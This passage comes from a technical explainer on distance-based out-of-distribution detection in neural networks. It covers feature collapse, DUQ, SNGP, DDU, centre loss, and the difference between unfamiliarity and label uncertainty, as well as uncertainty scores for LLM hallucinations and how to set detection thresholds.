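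Some training objectives actively encourage collapse. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data, on top of a network's embeddings. Part of its objective penalises the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix that holds the similarities between training embeddings. With two examples of similarity $k$, and ignoring noise, the determinant is

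$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & k\\ k & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-k^2$$

This shrinks to zero as the embeddings become identical, so the network can lower the penalty by moving them together.

### The gradient penalty in DUQ

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) tries to prevent collapse during training. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the softmax layer with class centroids that the network uses from the start. For class $c$, they compute

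$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class, $e_c$ is its centroid, $n$ is the length of the centroid vector, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. $K_c$ is 1 at the centroid and close to 0 far away. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute $K_c$ for every class and every image in the batch.
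2. Calculate a loss that pushes $K_c$ towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others.
3. Calculate how fast the sum of the $K_c$ changes as the pixels change, and add a penalty if this rate is too high or too low.
4. Update the network, and move each centroid slightly towards the average of its class in the batch.

The penalty in step 3 is

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

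where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is two-sided, so a squared gradient of 0.2 incurs the same cost as one of 1.8. A one-sided penalty would punish only values above 1 and would allow a constant function, which gives every input the same output. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was certain only near the training data when it used the two-sided penalty. Its results were much worse with a one-sided penalty or none.

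It is less clear why the penalty works. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so at any one image the penalty constrains one direction and leaves 3,071 free. Collapse remains mathematically possible, and the case for the penalty is mostly empirical.

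DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. The researchers suspected the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, and with careful tuning they could then train the model. On house numbers, this version scored 88.7 with a reported spread of 6.3, while DDU, a simpler method, scored 89.6 with a spread of 1.6. According to *probly* (2026), DDU trains a classifier with spectral normalisation and then fits one Gaussian per class to its embeddings, so it is closely related to the Mahalanobis detector.

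### Spectral normalisation in SNGP

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, limits the layers of the network directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. It relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that a block computes $x + g(x)$ and not just $g(x)$. The method has these steps:

1. Estimate the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch.
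2. If the factor is above a chosen limit, scale the whole matrix down to that limit.
3. Repeat this throughout training, so that $g$ can never change much faster than its input.
4. In place of the usual output layer, use an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an embedding moves away from the training embeddings.

Suppose two inputs to a block are a distance $r$ apart, and their values of $g$ differ by at most $cr$, with $c$ below 1. The residual connection keeps the original difference, and $g$ changes the distance by at most $cr$, so the outputs are between $(1-c)r$ and $(1+c)r$ apart. The block therefore cannot map two different inputs to the same output. With $c = 0.5$, inputs 10 apart produce outputs between 5 and 15 apart.

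The guarantee weakens with depth. Ten such blocks in a row can multiply the distance between two inputs by anything from about 0.001 to 58, so they can still map distinct inputs to nearly the same point. Networks also reduce the number of dimensions. The network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used in 2021 turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, and no continuous mapping into fewer dimensions can keep every pair of distinct inputs apart. They mention reversible networks, which avoid this reduction and can guarantee the bound but need much more memory and can be hard to train.

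The DUE paper also shows that SNGP's upper limit on how much the network can stretch distances doesn't cover every layer. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, but batch normalisation, another common component, stretched some channels by a factor of up to about 12. DUE limits batch normalisation too. It also uses a different approximation of the Gaussian process, because SNGP can become more certain in regions with no training data as the training set grows. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP was appropriately uncertain in such a region after training on 1,000 points but confident there after training on a million.

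With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, one form of deep kernel learning had an AUROC of 49.8% without these limits and 95.9% with them, and another rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. But van Amersfoort and colleagues also changed the network from a VGG-19 to a wide ResNet, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preventing collapse.

### What a bound on distances can promise

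Both remedies aim at a two-sided bound. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, with constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$,

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

An upper bound on the distance between embeddings prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding. A lower bound, $L_1$ times the distance between the inputs, prevents collapse, in which inputs that are far apart get nearly the same embedding. If an OOD image is at least 10 from every training image and $L_1$ is 0.5, its embedding is at least 5 from every training embedding.

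This helps a nearest-neighbour detector more than a centroid detector. A centroid is an average, so it can lie far from every training embedding, as in the example of dogs photographed close up and from afar. An OOD input can land on such a centroid and still be far from every training embedding, so the bound doesn't rule out a distance score of zero.

More seriously, the bound preserves distance in pixels, which is a poor guide to meaning. In a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing the brightness of every pixel by 0.2 moves the image by $0.2 \times 28 = 5.6$ and leaves the digit the same. Turning a 5 into a 6 might mean changing a dozen pixels from white to black, which moves the image by only $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. The bound therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the harmless change than for the one that alters the label.

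In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the same tension with two input variables, of which only the first determines the label. Both normally stay within a few units of zero, but a new input has a value of 1,000 for the second. The detector should probably flag this input if the second variable is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore the value if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them which response is correct. Forcing the network to be sensitive to every variable can also make accurate classification harder.

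### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

An embedding can also keep irrelevant cues. If the background, for example, correlates with a class in the training data, the network may rely on it, and the background then affects whether the detector counts an input as in-distribution.

Suppose every cat in the training data is indoors and every dog is outdoors. In a made-up embedding, the first number describes the animal's shape and averages −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. The second describes the setting and averages −1 indoors and 1 outdoors, with a variance of 0.01. The cat centroid is then (−1, −1) and the dog centroid is (1, 1).

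| New photograph | Embedding | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | (−1, 1) | 400 | 16 |
| Fox outdoors | (0.5, 1) | 409 | 1 |

With a threshold of 9, the detector flags the cat and accepts the fox as a dog. The setting varies so little within each class that the Mahalanobis distance weights it very heavily. Flagging the cat is not entirely a mistake, since the nearest-centroid rule would classify it as a dog. Accepting the fox is clearly a mistake, and the familiar setting contributes to it by adding nothing to the fox's distance from the dogs.

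Removing the background from the embedding does not always improve detection, because an unusual setting is sometimes the best evidence that an input is OOD. Testing a detector on photographs that vary the background and the object separately would show how much it relies on each. Shortcuts such as relying on the background arise by accident, but an attacker can also deliberately optimise an input to defeat these detectors.

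### Do tight clusters help?

Centre loss adds a term to the training objective that pulls each embedding towards the centre of its class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert f(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

Tighter clusters should make out-of-distribution inputs easier to detect, provided that those inputs don't also move closer to the centroids. Vareldzhan, Yurkov and Ushenin (2021) tested this in *Anomaly Detection in Image Datasets Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, using digits, clothing and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. Centre loss raised the F1 score of a Mahalanobis detector in all five experiments, by more than 0.03 in three of them.

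Their plots suggest a reason. With centre loss, ID embeddings gathered around their centroids and OOD embeddings gathered around zero. If a centroid lies 4 units from zero, an embedding at zero is 2 standard deviations away when the class has a standard deviation of 2, but 8 away when it has a standard deviation of 0.5.

In the single-author preprint *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found instead that centre loss made OOD detection slightly worse. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC over three OOD datasets of 93.66% with centre loss and 94.83% without it. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the space between classes and make the covariance matrix unstable.

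The difference of 1.17 points comes from one training run of each version. When Ray repeated the version with centre loss from five random starting points, its AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so chance alone could explain the gap. In another comparison, the paper describes an increase from 93.66% to 93.77% as a decline, so its claims about small differences may be unreliable.

The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Ray's score comes from a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures and was trained on house numbers and random noise labelled as OOD. Vareldzhan and colleagues also tested a detector trained on OOD examples, and centre loss lowered its F1 by as much as 0.19. Centre loss could therefore help a plain distance but harm a detector trained on OOD examples, which would be compatible with both papers. The evidence that it helps a plain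 distance is modest, since it comes from five small experiments. Supervised contrastive learning, which also pulls classes together, gave better distance-based detection than ordinary training in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, but it changes much more than how tight the clusters are.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can tighten clusters without an extra loss term through neural collapse, in which each class's embeddings shrink towards a single point. This could make OOD inputs easier to detect if their embeddings stay spread out, but if the network maps an OOD input to one of those points, its embedding can't be distinguished from the class's. Complete collapse would also leave no variance within classes, so the tied covariance would have no inverse.

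Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and others, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved OOD detection but made the network worse at handling shifted inputs correctly. A system that should classify blurred dogs and reject airplanes needs both abilities, so it can't simply maximise collapse. Plain distance scores can also get worse while accuracy improves, as happened over a long period with the bacteria classifier that Ren and colleagues trained.

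Collapse often occurs on the training data but not on the test data. The covariance matrix then underestimates how much new ID inputs vary, so these inputs can get distance scores far above those of the training examples.

### Rankings that change with the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether the amount of collapse could predict which detector works best. They compared 22 scores on a VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a ViT fine-tuned from a pretrained model. For OOD detection, they compared OOD inputs only with ID inputs that the network had classified correctly, and measured the error rate among accepted inputs as the threshold varies. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with AUROCs.

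On the convolutional network, scores based on the logits did best for near-OOD inputs. Scores based on the geometry of the embedding, such as the angle to a class centroid or the distance to a decision boundary, became more competitive as the OOD inputs grew less similar to the training data. The fine-tuned ViT showed much weaker collapse, and the scores ranked differently. The best ones often measured the error in reconstructing an embedding from a few main directions of the training data.

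The Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores on these small datasets. Scaling embeddings to unit length improved it in 93% of the comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% of those on the ViT, but seldom moved it into the top group. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the unscaled version was best in 6%. A ranking from CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for a larger system.

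The training recipe affects out-of-distribution detection even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study in which Krumpl and others tested detectors on 56 ImageNet models, all 50-layer ResNets. No detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that use strong regularisation to raise accuracy further.

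To choose a detector without OOD data, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on eight measurements of collapse from the VGG-13 models and applied it to ResNet-18 models. For each model, the predictor shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. They then measured regret, which is how much worse the best shortlisted score was than the best of all 22.

| OOD inputs | Best fixed score | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
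|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduced regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score, but a random shortlist of the same size gave more than half of this improvement, because the best of eight scores has an advantage over any one of them. The collapse measurements add information, but a developer would still have to choose among eight scores without OOD data. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlist was about as good as a random one.

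### The best layer depends on the input

A feature missing from the last hidden layer may still be present earlier in the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on chest X-rays by adding artificial marks to images that a ResNet-18 could otherwise classify, then measuring the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. Grey squares were hard to detect at the last hidden layer and easier to detect in earlier layers. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and the layer weighting that worked best for one mark worsened detection of the other.

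They then turned to real differences between patients: the pacemaker test described earlier, and a second test in which networks trained only on men received images of women. The task in both cases was to recognise fluid around the lungs, which gives a network little reason to keep information about pacemakers. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| OOD images | Network | Last hidden layer | Sum of all layers | Sum without last hidden layer | Best single layer |
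|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| Pacemakers | VGG-16 | 55.8 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| Women | ResNet-18 | 55.6 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Women | VGG-16 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

The last hidden layer, which is the standard choice, was the worst in every row. The best single layer was 17 to 21 points better, but finding it required the OOD test images. Adding the distances from all the other layers achieved about half to nearly nine tenths of that gain without those images.

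Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed running several detectors instead of searching for one best layer. They split the network into four parts and summed the layers' distances within each part, first scaling each layer's distance by its mean and standard deviation on the training data so that no layer dominated the sum. With the ResNet, the AUROC for detecting pacemakers rose from 61.9% in the first part to 76.1% in the last, slightly above that of the best single layer.

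They also combined four such detectors, using only distances after ReLU operations, and flagged an image if any of the four did. On pacemakers and women together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of ID and OOD accuracy) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They tuned the four thresholds for these two OOD tasks, so 71.4% is an upper limit on what the approach could achieve without knowing which OOD inputs to expect.

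## What a distance says about uncertainty, and what it does not

Even if an embedding keeps every feature that matters, the distance score is not the probability that a prediction is wrong. An input far from the training data can still have only one plausible label among the known ones, and an input close to the training data can have no clear label.

A distance score measures only how unfamiliar an input is, and it is easy to confuse with label uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. Label uncertainty can remain no matter how much data the developers collect, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data and shrinks as the data grow.

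### Four points and two centroids

In a new made-up embedding, the cat centroid is at (0, 0) and the dog centroid is at (4, 0). The two classes are equally common, and both are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary Euclidean distance. In two dimensions, 95% of a class's points have a squared distance below 5.99 from their own centroid, so the detector uses 5.99 as its threshold on squared distance.

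If an input is either a cat or a dog, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a cat, as in the earlier derivation of the softmax from Gaussian classes.

| Embedding | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Probability of cat | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 12.25 | 99.8% | Accepts |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 50% | Accepts |
| (−8, 0) | 64 | 144 | Almost 100% | Flags |
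| (2, 9) | 85 | 85 | 50% | Flags |

The first point is a typical cat. The second is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but it is not unfamiliar, since about 14% of cats lie at least as far from their centroid. The third is so far out that almost no cat would land there, but a dog would be even less likely to. The fourth is unfamiliar and equally likely to be either animal.

All four combinations are possible, so neither number can replace the other. For example, the points (−2, 0) and (2, 0) both have a distance score of 4, but (−2, 0) has a probability above 99.9999% of being a cat.

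### What a softmax over distances loses

One tempting way to get a confidence from distances is to put them through a softmax, which is what Bayes' rule amounts to here. For an input at $(x, y)$, the logit gap in favour of cat is

$$\tfrac12\big(d_{\text{dog}}^2-d_{\text{cat}}^2\big)=\tfrac12\big((x-4)^2+y^2-x^2-y^2\big)=8-4x$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances, so the second coordinate cancels, and the points (2, 0), (2, 9) and (2, 9000) all get exactly 50%. Rescaling the logits afterwards cannot recover how far each point is from the centroids.

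DUQ, the centroid-based network described in the previous section, avoids this by computing the value for each class separately. But Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that an ambiguous input lies between two centroids, so it too can look far from both. If the value is $e^{-d^2/2}$, the ambiguous input at (2, 0) gets 0.14 for each class, while the obvious cat at (−2, 0) gets 0.14 for cats and almost zero for dogs. DUQ uses only the largest value as its measure of certainty, so both inputs get the same certainty.

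### Doubt that more data would remove

So far the example has assumed that the true centroids are known. In practice, developers estimate them from a limited number of examples, and another sample would have given a slightly different classifier. With $n$ examples per class and the variances known, the logit gap at an input varies from one training sample to another with a standard deviation of about

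$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{cat}}^2+d_{\text{dog}}^2}{n}}$$

At (2, 9), this is 4.1 with ten examples per class, so one classifier might report 98% cat and another 98% dog. With 1,000 examples per class it is 0.41, and most classifiers report between 40% and 60%. With 100,000, they all report close to 50%.

For a fixed amount of data, the classifiers vary more at inputs far from the centroids, so researchers use distance as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, but it is a loose one. At (−8, 0), the standard deviation with ten examples is 4.6, but the gap is 40, so all of these classifiers would label the input "cat". Also, the squared distance at (2, 9) stays near 85 however large $n$ becomes.

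An ensemble measures this kind of disagreement by training several networks and comparing their answers. The usual measure of spread is entropy, which for two classes is 0 bits when one label is certain and 1 bit for a coin toss. The entropy of the networks' average answer splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\tfrac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{label uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

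Suppose one network assigns 98% probability to cat and another assigns 98% to dog. Their average is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The difference of 0.86 bits comes from their disagreement and is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had assigned 50% to each class, the entropy of the average would still be 1 bit, but there would be no disagreement.

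Either network from this pair would have appeared confident on its own. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy and the ensemble disagrees more about the first, at least one network must have a lower softmax entropy on the first than on the second. A developer with only one network can't know whether it is one of these.

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all, because it would vanish with unlimited in-distribution data, while OOD inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they took features from an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on them to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used a Laplace approximation to replace the layer's single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed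 and OOD detection got worse, until it was nearly as poor as with a single set of weights.

The experiment covers one linear layer, whose weights a large dataset can determine. Whole networks can give the same outputs on every ID input and still extrapolate differently elsewhere, so some disagreement in an ensemble might remain even with unlimited data. How much would remain is an open question, and it may not be enough to detect OOD inputs.

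The objection doesn't apply to distance scores, because they aren't epistemic uncertainty in this sense. Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty more loosely, as a quantity that is high for an unseen input and falls once that input joins the training set. The distance to the nearest training example fits this definition exactly, since it falls to zero. The distance to a centroid fits it much less well. Adding one cat at (2, 9) to 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs lowers that point's squared Mahalanobis distance only from 85 to about 81, so the detector would still flag an input it had been fitted on.

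### Label uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues found that detectors that use label uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs fail in two ways. They flag familiar inputs that have no single right label, and they accept unfamiliar inputs that resemble one known class much more than the others. We would expect both failures if label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such images and found that the label uncertainty of five models was much higher on them than on other ID images. This is reasonable for a classifier that has to choose one label, but it is a problem for a detector, because the AUROC for telling these images from the OOD photographs in ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6.

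The opposite failure was clearest on photographs of striped textures. The models' predictions were as confident on these as on ordinary ImageNet images, and every output-layer score was close to chance at telling the two apart.

The same researchers tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset. On two others, its uncertainty scores had an FPR95 above 95% (SNLI) and 92% (QNLI). Random scores would have an FPR95 of 95%. SNLI is a slightly unfair test because it has the same task and the same three labels, so a model that is confident there may be right. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so the model's low uncertainty there is more worrying.

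One response is to train the classifier to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes to the training data and trains the network to assign them equal probability under every label. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, because the network had become uncertain about images it could previously have classified correctly.

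Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence does not reliably improve detection. When Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of the two scores, the sum improved detection on textures for some models but had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. The sum also hides why an input was flagged. A high total may come from an ambiguous but ordinary photograph, for which a second opinion could help, or from an object for which the classifier has no label.

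### Keeping two scores

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the method that Mukhoti and colleagues propose, reports the two quantities separately. It needs only one network and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training data through it once and fit a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, with a separate covariance for each.
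3. For a new input, add up the densities of its embedding under all these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is. A low total indicates high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax as the label uncertainty. If it is low, disregard the softmax.

In the cat-and-dog example, the density is 0.070 at (0.5, 0), 0.022 at (2, 0), and practically zero at the other two points. Entropy then separates the clear cat at (0.5, 0) from the point at (2, 0), which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The near-certain softmax output at (−8, 0) no longer matters, because the density has already ruled that point out.

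The softmax is worth keeping even though the Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, because the Gaussians that best describe where embeddings lie generally don't give the best class probabilities. In a synthetic dataset from Mukhoti and colleagues, 4% of the labels were wrong, and the fitted Gaussians assigned no label uncertainty to a point that this noise had made ambiguous. Keeping the softmax also lets a developer recalibrate its probabilities without changing the density.

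The next table gives AUROCs in percent for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

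DDU does about as well as an ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a 50-layer ResNet beat the alternatives, but its AUROC was only 59.44%. The disagreement of three networks scored 55.46%, and softmax entropy scored 50.65%. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU fell to 51.73%, below the ensemble's 56.56%.

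A method could pass these OOD detection tests without separating the kinds of uncertainty. A better test uses Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous ones with several plausible labels. They used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it ranged from low to high on the clothing. DDU's density separated the clothing from the digits, but clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities.

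The separation matters in active learning, where a system chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. The network learns more from labels for unfamiliar digits than from labels for ambiguous ones, which mostly add noise. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and let each method choose five more at a time from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, but choosing by softmax entropy never got beyond about 50%.

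These results support using density to find examples worth labelling, but density doesn't measure how much evidence the network has. If a set of ten examples and a set of ten thousand have the same mean and covariance, the fitted Gaussian is the same for both, and so is the density at each point.

DDU also doesn't specify how to combine its two scores into a single ranking. According to *probly*, the default implementation has no combined score, so a system that abstains on its least certain predictions falls back on softmax entropy. Such a system would keep the prediction at (−8, 0), the error that the density was supposed to prevent.

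### Ranking errors on familiar inputs

In practice, a developer may not need to know why a prediction is doubtful. If wrong predictions tend to get larger scores than right ones, the score is useful whatever it measures.

The cat-and-dog example partly supports this reply. About 2.3% of the ID inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary at $x = 2$. Their squared distance to the nearest centroid averages 3.8, compared with 1.9 for correctly classified inputs, because the boundary is fairly far from both centroids.

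Real embeddings have many more directions, and the noise in them can hide such a gap. If the classes differed in only one of 1,000 directions, the AUROC for using distance to separate wrong predictions from right ones would be about 0.51. The other 999 directions would not affect the softmax. Distance can rank errors well in such an embedding only if the misclassified inputs are also unusual in other ways.

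Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They compared 46 scores on four tasks and three small open models from 2023. They defined a hallucination as a statement that is not supported by the text supplied to the model or by knowledge it should have from training.

For the Mahalanobis distance, they averaged a model's internal vectors over all the tokens (pieces of words) in a response and measured how far the average was from a single centroid. They estimated the centroid and covariance from 1,000 training examples of the same task. The AUROC, averaged here over the three models, is the probability that a bad response gets a higher score than a good one.

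| Score | Answers from a supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Questions about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity and distance combined | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
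| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Sequence probability assigns a response more uncertainty the less probable its whole token sequence is. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so the response's length has less effect. Semantic density compares the response with others sampled from the same model, which is loosely similar to using an ensemble. In the last task, a response counts as bad if it fails to reject the false premise.

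The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that such distances are best read as signals of "familiarity", not of confidence in a response. They suggest that a hallucinated response doesn't have to look unusual, since it comes from the same model as the good ones. The test examples also came from the same tasks as the training examples, so there was little unfamiliarity to detect.

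That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.27, which means that hallucinated responses were usually closer to the centroid than sound ones. Length may partly explain this. An average over many tokens varies less and so tends to lie nearer the centroid, and longer responses to the supplied texts contained hallucinations more often. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73, better than sequence probability on that task, but would leave the AUROC for short answers at 0.50. A developer would need labelled errors to know to reverse the score.

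The combined score's results are also suspicious, because they match those of perplexity alone to two decimals even though the score averages the percentiles of perplexity and distance among the training examples. This would happen if nearly every test response were farther from the centroid than all the training responses, because the distance percentile would then almost always be 100%. That is plausible, since vectors in these models have at least 4,096 numbers, far too many for 1,000 examples to give a reliable covariance. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using this distance without careful fitting, but weaker evidence against using it with careful fitting.

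The reply is stronger for disagreement than for distance, but only on some tasks. Semantic density was the best score in the table on short factual answers but did worse than chance on two other tasks. Comparing samples from one model can also miss an error that the model repeats every time, whereas separately trained networks may disagree about it.

### Ranking errors under shift

Under a semantic shift every prediction is wrong, so a good OOD detector also ranks these errors well. Covariate shift is harder because the classifier may or may not label the shifted inputs correctly. A useful uncertainty score should rise as accuracy falls.

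In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether scores from a single network track the model's performance, which they call calibration. The more common definition is stricter and requires that predictions made with 80% confidence be right 80% of the time. They point out that a detector can separate ID from OOD inputs without regard to the classifier's answers, whereas calibration depends on which answers are right.

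One study compared DUQ, SNGP, DDU and MIR, which trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, with ensembles and softmax entropy. The tasks were image classification and labelling each pixel in street scenes, first with artificial corruptions of increasing strength and then with more realistic changes in a driving simulator. The single-network methods detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under both kinds of shift. Some ways of regularising the embedding were only weakly related to detection or calibration.

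DDU's good detection results do not necessarily mean that it predicts errors well. Brightening an image may move it a long way in the embedding without changing the predicted label, while a slight blur may move it less but remove the detail on which the label depends. A detector that flags the brightened image more strongly measures the shift correctly, even though the blurred image is more likely to be misclassified.

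### Turning a distance into an error probability

A distance becomes an uncertainty estimate once someone has measured how often the classifier is wrong at each distance. The developer collects inputs with known labels, runs the classifier, and records each distance score $D$ and whether the prediction was wrong. Grouping the inputs by distance and taking the share of errors in each group gives a simple map. A smooth alternative is a logistic curve:

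$$P(\text{error}\mid D) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bD)}}$$

Fitting sets $a$ and $b$ to match the observed errors. If the map is calibrated, the classifier is wrong on about 30% of the inputs that the map assigns a 30% chance of error.

Such a map can be right on average but uninformative about a particular input. In the cat-and-dog example, any map from the distance alone must assign (2, 0) and (−2, 0) the same error probability, although one prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong and the other is almost certainly right. Using the softmax entropy as a second input to the map would distinguish them.

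A map fitted only on ID data also has no examples to fit at large distances. No realistic sample of cats and dogs contains an input like (−8, 0), so the map's value there comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Adding labeled shifted images fills this gap, but only for the kinds of shift they include. Suppose that at a distance score of 100 the classifier misclassifies 40% of blurred images and 5% of brightened ones. A map fitted on blurred images would then overstate the risk for brightened images eightfold.

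The error rate among flagged inputs also depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs, and the classifier is wrong on a fifth of the flagged ID inputs and on every OOD input. About 31% of the flagged predictions are wrong if 1% of all inputs are OOD, and 84% are wrong if 20% are OOD. A map fitted under the first condition would badly understate the risk under the second, even with the same detector and classifier.

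One way to adjust is to estimate the shift while the system is in use. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) compares a model's outputs on new, unlabelled images with its outputs on corrupted ID images, whose labels are known. The developer can then correct the confidence scores for the apparent strength of the shift. The paper reports good results even on kinds of corruption not used for the adjustment. The method adjusts the classifier's confidence instead of a distance, but the same idea could be applied to a distance map. It would help little with new classes, because the corrupted cats and dogs used for comparison all belong to known classes, and an airplane does not.

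## Setting the threshold

A gate needs a cut-off to turn an estimated error probability into a decision about whether the system acts. The cut-off is usually a single distance beyond which an input counts as unfamiliar. Benchmark results are little help in choosing it because their main measure, AUROC, averages over all possible thresholds.

### What AUROC leaves out

Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9 but accept very different shares of OOD inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose that with the first detector, 90% of OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 10% score below every ID input. With the second, every OOD input scores above 90% of the ID inputs and below the remaining 10%. The first detector accepts 10% of the OOD inputs. The second accepts all of them, because its threshold falls among the unusual ID inputs that score above every OOD input.

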